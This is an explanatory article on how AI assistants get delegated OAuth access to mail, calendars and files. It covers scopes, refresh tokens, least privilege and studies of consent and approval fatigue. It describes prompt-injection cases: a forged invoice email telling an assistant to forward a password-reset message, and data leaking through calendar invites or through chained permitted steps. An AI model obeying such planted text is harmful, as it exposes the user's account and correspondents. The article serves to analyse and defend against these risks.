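# Delegated access to personal accounts and the consent model behind AI assistants

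## What it means to connect an assistant to an account

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that reads data and takes actions for a person. Connecting one to an account means giving it access to a mailbox, a calendar or a store of documents, so it can look things up and make changes there without the person copying anything across. People usually call an assistant an "agent" when they want to emphasize that it acts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from agents, which decide as they run what to do next and then do it on outside services.

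By late 2026, such connections are an ordinary consumer feature. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, all users of its assistant, Claude, can connect it to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and it can then search and send mail, create and delete events, and share files or move them to the trash. OpenAI's ChatGPT connects to the same services. Since 28 August 2026, subscribers on several paid plans have been able to connect more than one Google account and query them in a single conversation, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026).

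### How a connected assistant works

Suppose Maya has connected an assistant to her mail, calendar and documents. She asks it to find her dentist's invoice and put the payment date in her calendar.

The language model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It receives Maya's instruction and a list of tools, each a named operation, such as searching mail or creating an event, with a description and the inputs it takes. South notes that many of these tools are wrappers around interfaces that services already offered to ordinary programs. The model picks the search tool and writes a query, perhaps "dentist" and "invoice". The assistant's software sends the query to the account provider, the company that runs the mailbox, with a credential showing that Maya has allowed access. The provider checks the credential and returns the matching messages. The software then adds their text to the model's context,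 the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The model reads the messages, finds a date and calls the calendar tool, and the software sends the provider another request to create the event.

Maya's instruction is less precise than anything she could have given an older program. South observes that a button click or a submitted form is a clear and auditable record of what someone intended, whereas an agent has to infer the intention from ordinary language, and sometimes from a forwarded thread or a scanned page. If Maya has two invoices from the dentist, one already paid, the agent has to work out which one she means. Its search may also return an appointment reminder, a letter from her insurer and a note from a friend who recommended the practice, and the model may read all of them before it picks the invoice.

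What the model can read also depends on the product. Claude's Gmail connector can read the name and type of an attachment but not its contents, so it could not find the date on an invoice sent as a PDF unless the date also appeared in the message. Grok, xAI's assistant, can read the contents of attachments, according to xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*.

Many tools now reach assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by other services. According to Frontegg's *What is MCP (Model Context Protocol)?*, Anthropic announced it in November 2024, and a fund under the Linux Foundation has hosted it since December 2025. A company that wants assistants to use its service runs an MCP server, which describes the service's tools. Any assistant that follows the standard can connect to the server, so developers do not have to write a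 separate link for every pairing of assistant and service. The protocol distinguishes resources, which are read-only data that the application chooses to supply, from tools, which the model itself decides to call. MCP's initial design had no way to check who was calling. Its developers later settled on OAuth, the standard that lets a user allow one service to act on an account held at another.

### The parties

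Maya knows she is dealing with two companies, the assistant company and the account provider. The assistant company runs the model, holds the credentials for her account and decides what happens to the data it retrieves. Anthropic, for instance, keeps retrieved data with the chat in which Claude used it, and Maya can delete both together. The account provider stores her mail and sets the terms for assistants' access to it. In late November 2026, Google announced new controls on assistants' access to Gmail, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

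Sometimes the same company provides both the account and the assistant. Google runs Gmail and also makes Gemini, which can draw on it. *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026) announced a round-the-clock agent called Gemini Spark, and The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* reported that it takes context from Gmail and Google Docs without manual setup. This is convenient, but it also removes the step where a user of a rival assistant would at least see a list of what she was giving it access to.

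The makers of other tools Maya might have connected, such as a design service or a property site, are easier to overlook. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that an app the user has enabled may receive relevant context from the user's conversations and saved memories, along with their approximate location. By that description, a detail that ChatGPT read in Maya's mail and repeated in the conversation could reach another company.

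When Maya connects her mailbox, she also gives the assistant access to messages from her dentist, her sister and her colleagues, who have connected nothing themselves. Other people's words make up most of what a mailbox contains. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* openly describes using connected data for insights about the user, her relationships and "people in your world".

Correspondents matter for security as well as privacy, because anyone who knows Maya's address can put text in front of her assistant. Prompt injection is text in an email, document or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a message with the subject "Dental invoice" might include, below the figures, a line telling the assistant to forward Maya's latest password-reset email to an outside address. An ordinary mail program would only display that line. A language model receives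 both the stranger's line and Maya's request as text in its context, and it may act on the wrong one. The harm depends largely on what the agent can access. An agent that cannot send mail cannot forward the email, although it might still leak information through another tool.

### From shared passwords to standing access

Before delegated access became common, people who wanted a program to read their mail gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form. It could access far more than it needed, and the owner couldn't limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. The owner could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which locked out all the others too. A breach at any of these programs exposed the password and everything it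 protected.

Delegated access lets a program use a person's account with their permission but without their password. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photos stored on another site. The owner signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service its own credential, called an access token, which has a limited lifetime and one or more scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail. Some services still use the older method of giving the program a password. To connect an iCloud mailbox to ChatGPT, for example, a user enters an app-specific password, which Apple generates for use with a single program.

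Printing a set of photos is a single job with an obvious end, but an assistant's connection rarely is. Hardt also provided for a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can use to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. This allows standing access, which is delegated access that continues between tasks until it expires or someone revokes it. If Maya's assistant had access for one task only, it would read the invoice, create the event and then be unable to do either again. With standing access, it can open the same mailbox months later and read messages written after she agreed. Google tells users that Gemini will have access to data they add to connected apps in future.

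Standing access is useful. OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, with conditions on the sender or subject, and the monitoring stops when the user disconnects Gmail. If Maya had asked her assistant to enter every future dental invoice in her calendar, it would have needed access while she was asleep or at work. Even for occasional questions, few people would want to sign in and approve a list of scopes each time. But Maya asked for only one date from one invoice, and she made the same connection she would have made for the ongoing calendar task.

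### What the task needs and what the connection gives

Maya's request only requires the assistant to find and read one message and create one calendar event. Finding the message means searching the whole mailbox, but the provider can run the search and return only the matches, so the assistant doesn't have to read the rest.

A typical connection grants much more access. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of its help page on Google data, lists the scopes that ChatGPT's Google apps use. The mail scope is gmail.modify, which Google describes as permission to read, compose and send email from the account. It excludes only immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The calendar scope is calendar.events, which covers events on all the user's calendars, according to Google's programming reference page *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*. For documents, OpenAI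 lists several read-only scopes and the full drive scope, which ChatGPT needs to change, share or delete files.

| Part of the account | What Maya's request needs | What the connection can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Find and read one message | Read every message; write and send mail in her name |
| Calendar | Create one event | View and edit events on all her calendars |
| Documents | Nothing, if the invoice came by email | See, edit, create and delete every file |

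Maya can reduce this a little. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, she can connect fewer Google apps, so she could leave out her documents. For each app she connects, she must approve every permission requested, so she cannot let ChatGPT read her Gmail without also letting it send email.

The gap between the two columns violates least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its current job needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the principle its classic statement. Least privilege limits the damage from any failure, which is useful because nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent can go wrong. An agent might misread an instruction, choose the wrong tool or obey a planted line in an email, but without a sending scope it will not send mail through the account. Google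 advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can.

xAI's design comes closer to the principle. Its basic Gmail and Calendar connections are read-only, and it requests scopes for writing and sending only when an organization's administrators enable those functions. Under this design, Maya's task would run with permission to read mail and edit the calendar. The assistant could not forward her password-reset message by email in response to the forged invoice, though it could still read her entire mailbox.

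Another approach is to give the assistant its own account. For a connector that a whole team shares, Anthropic recommends a dedicated Google account, which has no access until people share particular folders and calendars with it. In October, *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) reported on agents for work that will have their own Gmail accounts. A separate account suits calendars and folders, which people already share item by item. It suits a personal mailbox less well, because the dentist writes to Maya's address and she would have to forward the invoice herself, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

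The argument for wide access is that an assistant is useful because it can handle requests nobody foresaw. Tomorrow Maya may want a contract from her documents or a reply to her landlord. South acknowledges that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege. Assistant companies have mostly chosen flexibility, which spares users repeated interruptions but leaves them relying on the agent's judgment for limits that the credential could have imposed.

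### Three meanings of permission

Suppose the search for the invoice also returns a message in which Maya's sister describes an illness and mentions the dentist. Asking whether the assistant had permission to read that message raises at least three separate questions, which can have different answers.

The account provider determines what the assistant can do by checking the scope of its token. The scope gmail.modify covers every message in the mailbox, including, for example, those from the user's sister, and the provider does not check why the assistant wants a message.

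Maya's request is open to interpretation. Opening a search result to rule it out seems a fair part of looking for an invoice, but summarizing the sister's illness or storing it for later conversations does not. The token doesn't record this difference, so the boundary holds only if the model follows it or other software enforces it.

Under data-protection law, the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, must have a legal justification for the processing. Maya's click on an approval page is relevant to that justification, but it may not be enough even for her own data. The message also contains information about her sister, who has not approved anything.

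What the token allows, what Maya asked for, and what the law permits can all differ. The token allows the assistant to write to everyone Maya knows, though she didn't ask it to. If she told it to delete a thread permanently and immediately, the token would not allow it, even though her instruction was clear. If she told it to compile notes on her colleagues' health from her work email, the token might allow every step of a task that the law forbids.

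Assistant companies also use "permission" for settings inside their own products. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which determine when ChatGPT shows an approval prompt, a request during a task that the user allow one particular action. Changing the setting does not change the access the user has already granted. Claude works in a similar way. Google's page asks the user to allow sending, and Claude by default still seeks approval before it sends each message. Anthropic also states that Claude retrieves only the minimum information a request needs. These protections are useful, but they are commitments about how the company's software will behave, and the token would let the software do more.

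OpenAI treats plugins that can trade assets differently. A saved app permission "is not standing permission to trade", and the user must confirm each transaction separately in a step that the financial provider controls.

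## How OAuth grants access, and what a scope can and cannot express

Maya's assistant gets its token through the authorization-code flow, the usual OAuth sequence for letting a program into a person's account. The flow involves her browser, the assistant's software and the provider's authorization server, which signs people in and issues tokens. Maya types her password only on the provider's page. The assistant collects its tokens directly from the provider, so the tokens never pass through her browser. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes the sequence for software installed on a computer. An assistant that runs on its company's servers follows nearly the same steps.

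### From the Connect button to the first search

When Maya clicks the button to connect Gmail, the assistant's software generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, called the code verifier. It then computes a hash of the string, a value from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The software includes the hash, called the code challenge, in its request and keeps the string secret for use in a later step. This precaution, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), was added to OAuth after its initial release.

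The software now sends Maya's browser to Google with a request. Shortened, and with abbreviated scope names, it might look like this:

```
client_id             = mayas-assistant
redirect_uri          = (the assistant's return address)
response_type         = code
scope                 = gmail.modify calendar.events
access_type           = offline
state                 = 7f3a91...
code_challenge        = Xk9vQ2...
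code_challenge_method = S256
```

The client_id identifies the assistant, which its maker has registered with Google. The redirect_uri is the address where Google will send the browser afterwards. It must match one the maker registered, so an impostor cannot have the answer delivered elsewhere. Google returns the state value unchanged, so the software can check that an answer belongs to a request it made. The assistant uses the access_type line, an option in Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications*, to request access that continues when Maya is away. Only the scope line describes what the assistant will be able to do.

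Google signs Maya in, if necessary, and shows her a consent screen with the assistant's name, the services it would access and a summary of the scopes. The request has no field for the dentist or the invoice, so Google can't include them on the screen.

Google sends the browser back with an error if Maya refuses, or with an authorization code if she agrees. The code cannot open the mailbox by itself. The assistant's software sends it directly to Google's token server, along with the verifier it has kept. Google hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge in the original request. A match shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the flow. Another program on Maya's computer might intercept the code, but could not redeem it without the verifier.

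Google replies with an access token, the token's remaining lifetime, a refresh token and a list of the scopes Maya allowed. The assistant can now search her mail by sending the query "dentist invoice" with the access token attached. Google's *Method*, the reference page for listing Gmail messages, shows that the search returns only identifiers, up to 500 at a time. To read a message, the software makes a separate request for it. OAuth does not tie these later requests to the search. With the token, the software can fetch any message whose identifier it holds, including messages unrelated to dentists.

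### Bearer tokens and the length of a grant

Google issues the access token as a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it without other proof. Google advises programs to send tokens in a request header rather than in web addresses, which can end up in log files. Someone who copied Maya's access token from such a log could read her mail until the token expired. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* gives the usual lifetime as one hour.

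A stolen refresh token can do more damage, because desktop programs cannot reliably keep a secret and a thief who copies the token can keep exchanging it for new access tokens. Google offers a defence called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program creates a private key, ideally in hardware that prevents copying, and uses it to sign a new statement each time it requests a token. Google ties the refresh token to that key, so the token is useless to anyone without the key. DPoP is optional, and access tokens remain ordinary bearer tokens even with it. It also protects only against theft. If a line planted in an email misleads Maya's assistant, the assistant still holds the right key, and Google will accept its requests.

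The software can replace an expired access token by sending Google the refresh token, without Maya being present. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a working draft from a Google engineer, points out that this exchange only produces new tokens within the permission Maya has already given and doesn't renew that permission. The length of the assistant's access therefore depends on how long her permission lasts. Watson also notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire. The standard describes them only as "typically long-lasting".

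Each provider fills the gap with its own rules. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a vendor's guide for developers, lists the main reasons why a Google refresh token stops working:

- The user revokes the program's access.
- Nobody has used the token for six months.
- The user changes her password and the token includes Gmail scopes.
- The program exceeds its limit of refresh tokens for that user, which Google sets at 100 per account, with the oldest token failing first.

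Signing out does not end an assistant's access. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the browser session only starts the authorization, and the refresh token has a separate lifetime afterwards. Maya could sign out of Gmail every evening without interrupting her assistant. Changing her password would cut it off, but would also cut off every other program that reads her mail, much as it did when people shared their passwords.

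The six-month rule ends only idle connections, so it is less protective than it sounds. An assistant that checks Maya's mailbox every morning keeps using its token and never reaches the limit, even if she has forgotten that she connected it.

Microsoft handles continuing access with a separate permission, offline_access, which it labels "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". It adds that the permission "does not give the app any additional permissions". That is accurate about the kinds of data involved, but a program that can still read a mailbox months later, while the user is asleep, has considerably more access than one that can read it only for the next hour. Permission names mostly don't show this difference.

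Software makers have a practical reason to ask for offline_access. According to Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for an AI vendor's Outlook connector, users would otherwise have to sign in again about every hour, which would interrupt the connector's background copying of mail. Watson makes a similar point about time limits in general. Providers could already have offered them, but the risk of interrupting a service may have discouraged it, and programs that run in the background would be affected most.

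Under his draft, the provider would send the program two numbers: how long a refresh token can go unused, and how long the user's permission will last. Suppose Maya allows access for ten days and the provider wants the program to exchange its refresh token at least every seven. On the first day, the program would receive limits of seven and ten days. After an exchange on day seven, both limits would be three days, and the program could warn Maya that her permission was about to run out. Google already lets users choose a limited period in a few products, such as its Data Portability API, which transfers a copy of a person's data once.

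### The scopes on offer

Scopes determine what Maya's assistant can reach within that time. Programs reach Microsoft's mail, calendars and files through an interface called Microsoft Graph, where permission names consist of a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. Files.Read.All, for example, lets a program read every file the user can open. Google's names are less systematic, but its permissions allow similar things. The table matches the main permissions by what they allow.

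| What the program can do | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| See message headers but not text | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
| Read all mail | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Send mail without reading any | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Read and change mail without sending | No single scope | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Read, change and send mail | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite with Mail.Send |
| View events | calendar.events.readonly | Calendars.Read |
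| Create and change events | calendar.app.created (calendars the program made); calendar.events.owned (calendars the user owns); calendar.events (all her calendars) | Calendars.ReadWrite |
| Use only particular files | drive.file | Files.Read.Selected, with limited support |
| Read all the user's files | drive.readonly | Files.Read |
| Change and delete all the user's files | drive | Files.ReadWrite |

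The fourth row matters for assistants because a cautious design would let the assistant write a draft and leave the sending to Maya. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite allows this, since it covers creating, changing and deleting messages but not sending them. However, it also lets the assistant read and delete the rest of her mail. Google's scope for managing drafts, gmail.compose, also allows sending, as does gmail.modify. A Gmail assistant that is meant only to write drafts therefore depends on its own software to enforce that limit.

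Google classifies its scopes by sensitivity, and a scope's class determines how much vetting a program needs to use it. Google puts gmail.readonly and even gmail.metadata in the highest class, "restricted", and gmail.send one class lower. That order makes sense as a measure of how much of the user's data a program can see, but it fits agents less well, because an agent that can both read and send mail is easier to turn against its user than one that can only read it. Adding gmail.send may therefore matter more than its class indicates.

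The two companies come closest to offering permission for a single item when that item is a file. Google's *DriveScopes* describes drive.file as covering only the specific files that the user uses with the program. According to Google, the user gives the program access to a file by opening it with the program or sharing it through a file picker. Google puts this scope in its lowest class, whereas its *Restricted Scopes* places drive and drive.readonly in the highest. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers whose programs handle only specific files not to request the broad scopes.

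Microsoft's nearest counterpart lets a program read a selected file for only several hours, which is a sensible limit. But according to Microsoft's *permissions reference*, it works only with work or school accounts and an older kind of file extension, and programs should not use it to call Microsoft Graph directly. An assistant connected to a personal OneDrive could not rely on it.

Programs sometimes request more permissions than they need, even where the available permissions are fine-grained. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook*, the setup guide for another vendor's connector, tells developers to add eight permissions, including reading, changing and sending mail, access to mail that other people have shared with the user, and offline_access. Mail.Read is redundant because Mail.ReadWrite already includes reading. A connector for general use does need more permissions than a single task would,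 and this list reflects everything its users might ask for.

### The narrowest grant for the invoice

The gmail.metadata scope is too narrow for Maya's task, although it would avoid exposing the body of every message. The payment date is probably in the body or an attachment, which the scope does not cover. Google also does not allow programs to use its search parameter with this scope, so the assistant could not search for "dentist invoice". Google doesn't explain the restriction on that page, but searching message text would reveal much of what the program is not allowed to read.

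That leaves gmail.readonly as the smallest scope that lets the assistant search for the invoice and read it. For calendars, Google's *CalendarScopes* lists a narrower option, calendar.app.created, which lets a program make new calendars and manage the events on them but gives it no access to the others. The assistant could create a calendar named "Payments", which Maya would see next to her own, and put the date there. To use her main calendar, it would need calendar.events.owned, which would also let it change or delete every event on the calendars she owns. Google's list has no scope that only allows adding events.

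The assistant needs no scope for Maya's documents. It also needs no refresh token for a single task that finishes within an hour, so a server-based assistant can leave out the line that asks for offline access. Google always gives desktop programs a refresh token, so a careful program would revoke it once the event was in place. A program can do this by sending the token to an address Google provides. Revoking an access token also cancels its associated refresh token.

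With Microsoft, the equivalent would be Mail.Read and Calendars.ReadWrite, without offline_access. The calendar permission is wider than calendar.app.created because it would let the assistant change Maya's existing events. According to Unique, Calendars.ReadWrite does not cover calendars that other people have shared with the user.

This is much better than the connection Maya would probably have made. The assistant could not send or delete mail, see her existing appointments or open her documents, and its access would lapse within about an hour. But during that hour it could read every message in her mailbox, including her sister's account of an illness, her bank's letters and any password-reset messages. Google's listing method can include spam and trash, and gmail.readonly also covers her mail settings. Software can read a mailbox quickly. At 500 identifiers per request, listing 20,000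 messages takes 40 requests, and the software could then fetch any of them.

Data could also leak through the calendar. Google Calendar can email an event's details to its guests, so an assistant that obeyed a planted instruction might copy text from Maya's mail into an event on its own "Payments" calendar and invite an outsider. The calendar scopes do not distinguish events with guests from events without them. Removing gmail.send closes the most direct route but leaves this one open. Choosing scopes by name generally carries this risk, because the name describes what an operation is usually for, while an attacker looks for what else it can do.

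Google has scopes narrower than gmail.readonly for add-ons that run inside Gmail. Two of them have names that refer to the "current message". One lets an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on, and the other only while the add-on is running. These scopes are Gmail's closest equivalent to the file picker. They would suit Maya only if she found and opened the invoice herself before asking the assistant to handle it, but finding it was the first half of her request.

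### What a grant fixes and what it leaves open

A grant specifies which application may act, on which account, and what kinds of action it may take. Maya's assistant can use its Google Calendar token to access her calendar but not her Google contacts. Another company's program cannot use her approval of the assistant to get its own token.

The grant identifies the application by the client_id its maker registered. It does not record which language model the application uses or which features it had when Maya agreed. If the company replaced the model or added a feature that summarized her friendships, the existing grant would cover the new version as long as it needed no further scopes. The token would still work even if the company's contract with the provider forbade the new use.

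Microsoft states that a program with delegated access cannot reach anything that the user could not reach herself. In its example, Tom's application has permission to read all files but can open only those that Tom can already open. Much of what a user can open, however, belongs to other people. An employee may have access to folders that hundreds of colleagues have shared with a team. On personal accounts, Microsoft adds, even the plain Files.Read permission includes files that other people have shared with the user.

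The scopes leave out most of what Maya would say she had agreed to. They do not record why the assistant may read her mail or for which task. With permission to send, it can write to anyone, and a reply to the dentist needs the same scope as a message to her entire address book. The scopes do not limit how many messages it can read, and the access often has no end date. One criticism that applies to all these gaps is that scopes specify a kind of operation, such as "send", but never the particular operation.

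The gaps mattered less for older programs, whose developers decided on the purpose when they wrote the code. A service that copies flight confirmations into a calendar uses its token the same way every day, so a user who approved the scopes could form a fair idea of what it would do. OAuth leaves the purpose to the program, but a general assistant's purpose is still undecided when the user grants access. The user supplies it afterwards, in a new instruction each time, and the assistant uses the same token for every instruction.

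The provider can see a message's recipient, count the messages a program fetches and check the time, so it could enforce limits on all three if the grant contained them. No permission format will let it enforce a limit on purpose, because a request to open her sister's message looks the same to Gmail whatever the assistant will use it for. A narrower grant can only reduce how much data is available to misuse.

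### Asking later, and ticking fewer boxes

The present system already allows one improvement, called incremental authorization, in which a program asks for each scope when it first needs it instead of asking for them all when the user connects. Google recommends this. In its example, a program that can save events to a calendar should ask for calendar access only when the user presses "Add to Calendar". Maya's assistant would ask to read her mail when she mentioned the invoice, and ask for access to her calendar once it had found a date. It would not need to ask for access to her documents until she wanted something from them.

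This makes the request easier to understand, because Maya would see it next to the task that explains it. It also keeps unused parts of her account closed to the assistant. But permissions accumulate. If a program sets include_granted_scopes, an option in Google's developer guides, its new token covers both the new scope and those the user allowed before. Nothing in the flow removes a scope when the task that needed it ends, so after a year of varied requests, Maya's assistant might hold every scope it would otherwise have requested on the first day. The method also requires someone to be there to answer, so if the assistant finds at night that it needs another scope, it has to wait for her.

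Google also lets users decline part of a request. When a program asks for several scopes, the consent screen can show a checkbox for each, and the program must check the returned list to see which ones it received. Google tells developers to handle partial approval gracefully, typically by switching off the features that depend on the missing scope. But in organizations, programs that an administrator has marked as trusted skip the checkboxes and get all the scopes or none.

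Checkboxes let a user accept or refuse permissions separately only if they belong to different scopes. If the assistant requests gmail.readonly and gmail.send, Maya can allow reading and refuse sending. If it requests gmail.modify, which covers both, she has to accept or refuse them together. The developer therefore decides how much choice the user gets by choosing which scopes to request. The developer can also require the user to approve every requested scope, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

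Google warns developers that the more scopes a program requests, the less likely users are to consent. This should discourage developers from requesting access they don't need, but it might also encourage them to choose one broad scope over three narrow ones, since that makes a shorter list. Google tries to counter this by telling developers that users agree more readily to limited, clearly described scopes.

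### Rich Authorization Requests

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* is the standard that addresses the problem most directly. Torsten Lodderstedt, Justin Richer and Brian Campbell published it in 2023 as RFC 9396. It adds a parameter, authorization_details, in which a program describes the access it wants as structured data. Unlike a scope, an entry in this parameter can contain values that apply to a single request. The standard's example is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant.

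For Maya's task, such a request might look like this. The types and several of the fields are invented, since no common vocabulary for mail exists:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mail_search",
    "actions": ["search", "read"],
    "query": "dentist invoice",
    "max_messages": 5
  },
  {
    "type": "calendar_event",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_events": 1,
    "guests_allowed": false
  }
]
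```

Every entry has a type that determines which other fields it can contain. The standard defines a few common fields, such as actions, the kinds of data involved and an identifier for a particular resource, and leaves the rest to whoever designs the type. The authorization server must reject a request that contains a type it doesn't recognize or a field the type doesn't allow. Otherwise, it shows the user what the program is asking for, records what she approves and returns those details with the token. The service that holds the data then enforces the limits.

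With this grant, the assistant could read only five messages, whereas gmail.readonly would have let it read all of them. It could create one event, but the ban on guests would prevent it from sending calendar invitations. Someone reviewing the grant later could also tell roughly what Maya had asked for, which they could not tell from a list of scopes.

It would not give her a perfect boundary. Her sister's message mentions the dentist, so it might well be among the five. A forged invoice, which is what an attacker would write, would match the search too. The assistant might still read the planted line and enter a false payment date. But the attacker could gain much less from it, because the assistant would have no permission to fetch the password-reset message or send anything.

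General mail and calendar services have not taken this route. Google's current guide for desktop programs lists eight parameters for an authorization request, and authorization_details is not among them. Only the scope parameter describes the access itself. According to Microsoft's overview of Graph permissions, Graph also uses named permissions, together with administrative roles and, for services such as Teams, consent that covers a single team or chat. People who work on OAuth are still interested in the standard, and Watson's draft allows for time limits on rich authorization details as well as on scopes. But a developer building a Gmail or Outlook assistant today has to work with the scopes in the table above.

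The likely reasons are practical. RFC 9396 provides a general format and leaves each industry to define the details. Banks already had precise definitions of an amount, an account and a payee, which translate easily into fields. Mail has no agreed way to specify "the invoice from my dentist", and if Google and Microsoft each invented one, assistant companies would have to support both. Enforcement would also be harder. A provider can check a scope by comparing an operation with a short list, but to apply the five-message limit, Gmail would have to keep count of the messages already read under that grant, for every program and every task.

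Timing is probably the largest obstacle to detailed permissions. A person paying a merchant knows the amount and the payee before she approves the payment. When Maya first connects her assistant, she does not know what she will ask for next week, and the message containing an invoice can't be identified until the assistant has searched for it. She would therefore have to approve detailed permissions task by task. Providers already use the file picker to get a similar result for documents, because users would choose a file anyway. Searching a mailbox involves no such step, so Maya would have to review a separate request every time she wanted a date looked up.

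## What people understand when they allow access

Maya agrees to her assistant's access once on Google's consent screen, and then approves individual actions when prompted. An active agent can produce hundreds of these prompts. How much either kind of agreement means depends on what she understands at the time and how much attention she gives it.

### What people remember of the consent screen

People often forget the access they have granted. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared the access Google users remembered granting with the access shown in their accounts. The study predates today's AI assistants, but the apps it covered got access through the same kind of consent screen.

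In a survey of 432 people, 52% recalled giving a third-party app access to their Google account. For a second survey, 214 of them returned and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps connected to their account. The extension found at least one third-party app on 67% of the accounts. Among those who returned, 95 had earlier said that they didn't recall granting such access or were unsure, but 52 of them had an app connected.

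The 143 people with connected apps then answered questions about up to three of them. A third could not recall authorizing at least one, and about half had not known that at least one could reach their account data. The apps had held their access for 285 days on average, and in one case for almost seven years. About four in five people said they rarely or never reviewed which apps had access. Some had deleted an app from their phone and wrongly assumed that this ended its access to their account. The ability to revoke access at any time, which is one defence of standing access, is little help to someone who doesn't know the access exists.

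Participants worried more about basic personal details than about their mail or calendars. For the permission to see "personal info", 39% were at least moderately concerned. For each of the other five most common permissions, which included reading, sending and deleting all of a person's Gmail, the figure was under 30%. A mailbox contains most of those personal details and much more, but participants rated the Gmail permission the most necessary of the six and the personal-information permission the least. People who install a mail program can see why it needs their mail, while few can see why a game needs their personal information. Participants' concern may therefore reflect a reasonable judgment about why an app needs access, which is harder to make about a general assistant.

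Some participants also trusted an app because it connected to Google. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." The app had no such partnership, and Google told users on its screen to make sure they trusted the app. Only about ten answers expressed this view, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

Unclear wording does not seem to be the main obstacle. *OAuthHub* (2026), which proposes a system for giving apps less data, tested requests from three apps on 100 people. When asked, participants understood what they would be allowing. More than 40% were inclined to refuse the standard requests, and participants refused narrower versions less often. One worried that an app able to edit every event on her calendar might make mistakes. Participants were answering a survey, though, and people probably give a request less thought when they are waiting to use the app.

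After Balash and colleagues showed people their connected apps, about half said they would change a setting, and 53% wanted apps to seek approval every time they accessed the account. Agents that use approval prompts come fairly close to doing this.

### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Researchers who study privacy notices call a similar effect consent fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer acceptance rate of 97%.

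A high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random has the same rate but will catch only about one of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests should have been refused.

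Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they push back when a request means something to them. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is weak evidence about how carefully they check for danger.

The company also commissioned a test with a known right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

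Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it reports that customers get more work done with fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than Maya would be with her own mail. The setting is less likely to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because it stayed the same throughout. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

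### Prompts that leave out what matters

Fatigue from the session cannot fully explain the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

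The same problem arises with mail and documents. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the recipient and the act of sending, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how acceptable steps can together produce a result the user prohibited.

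In one study, 80 volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
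| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
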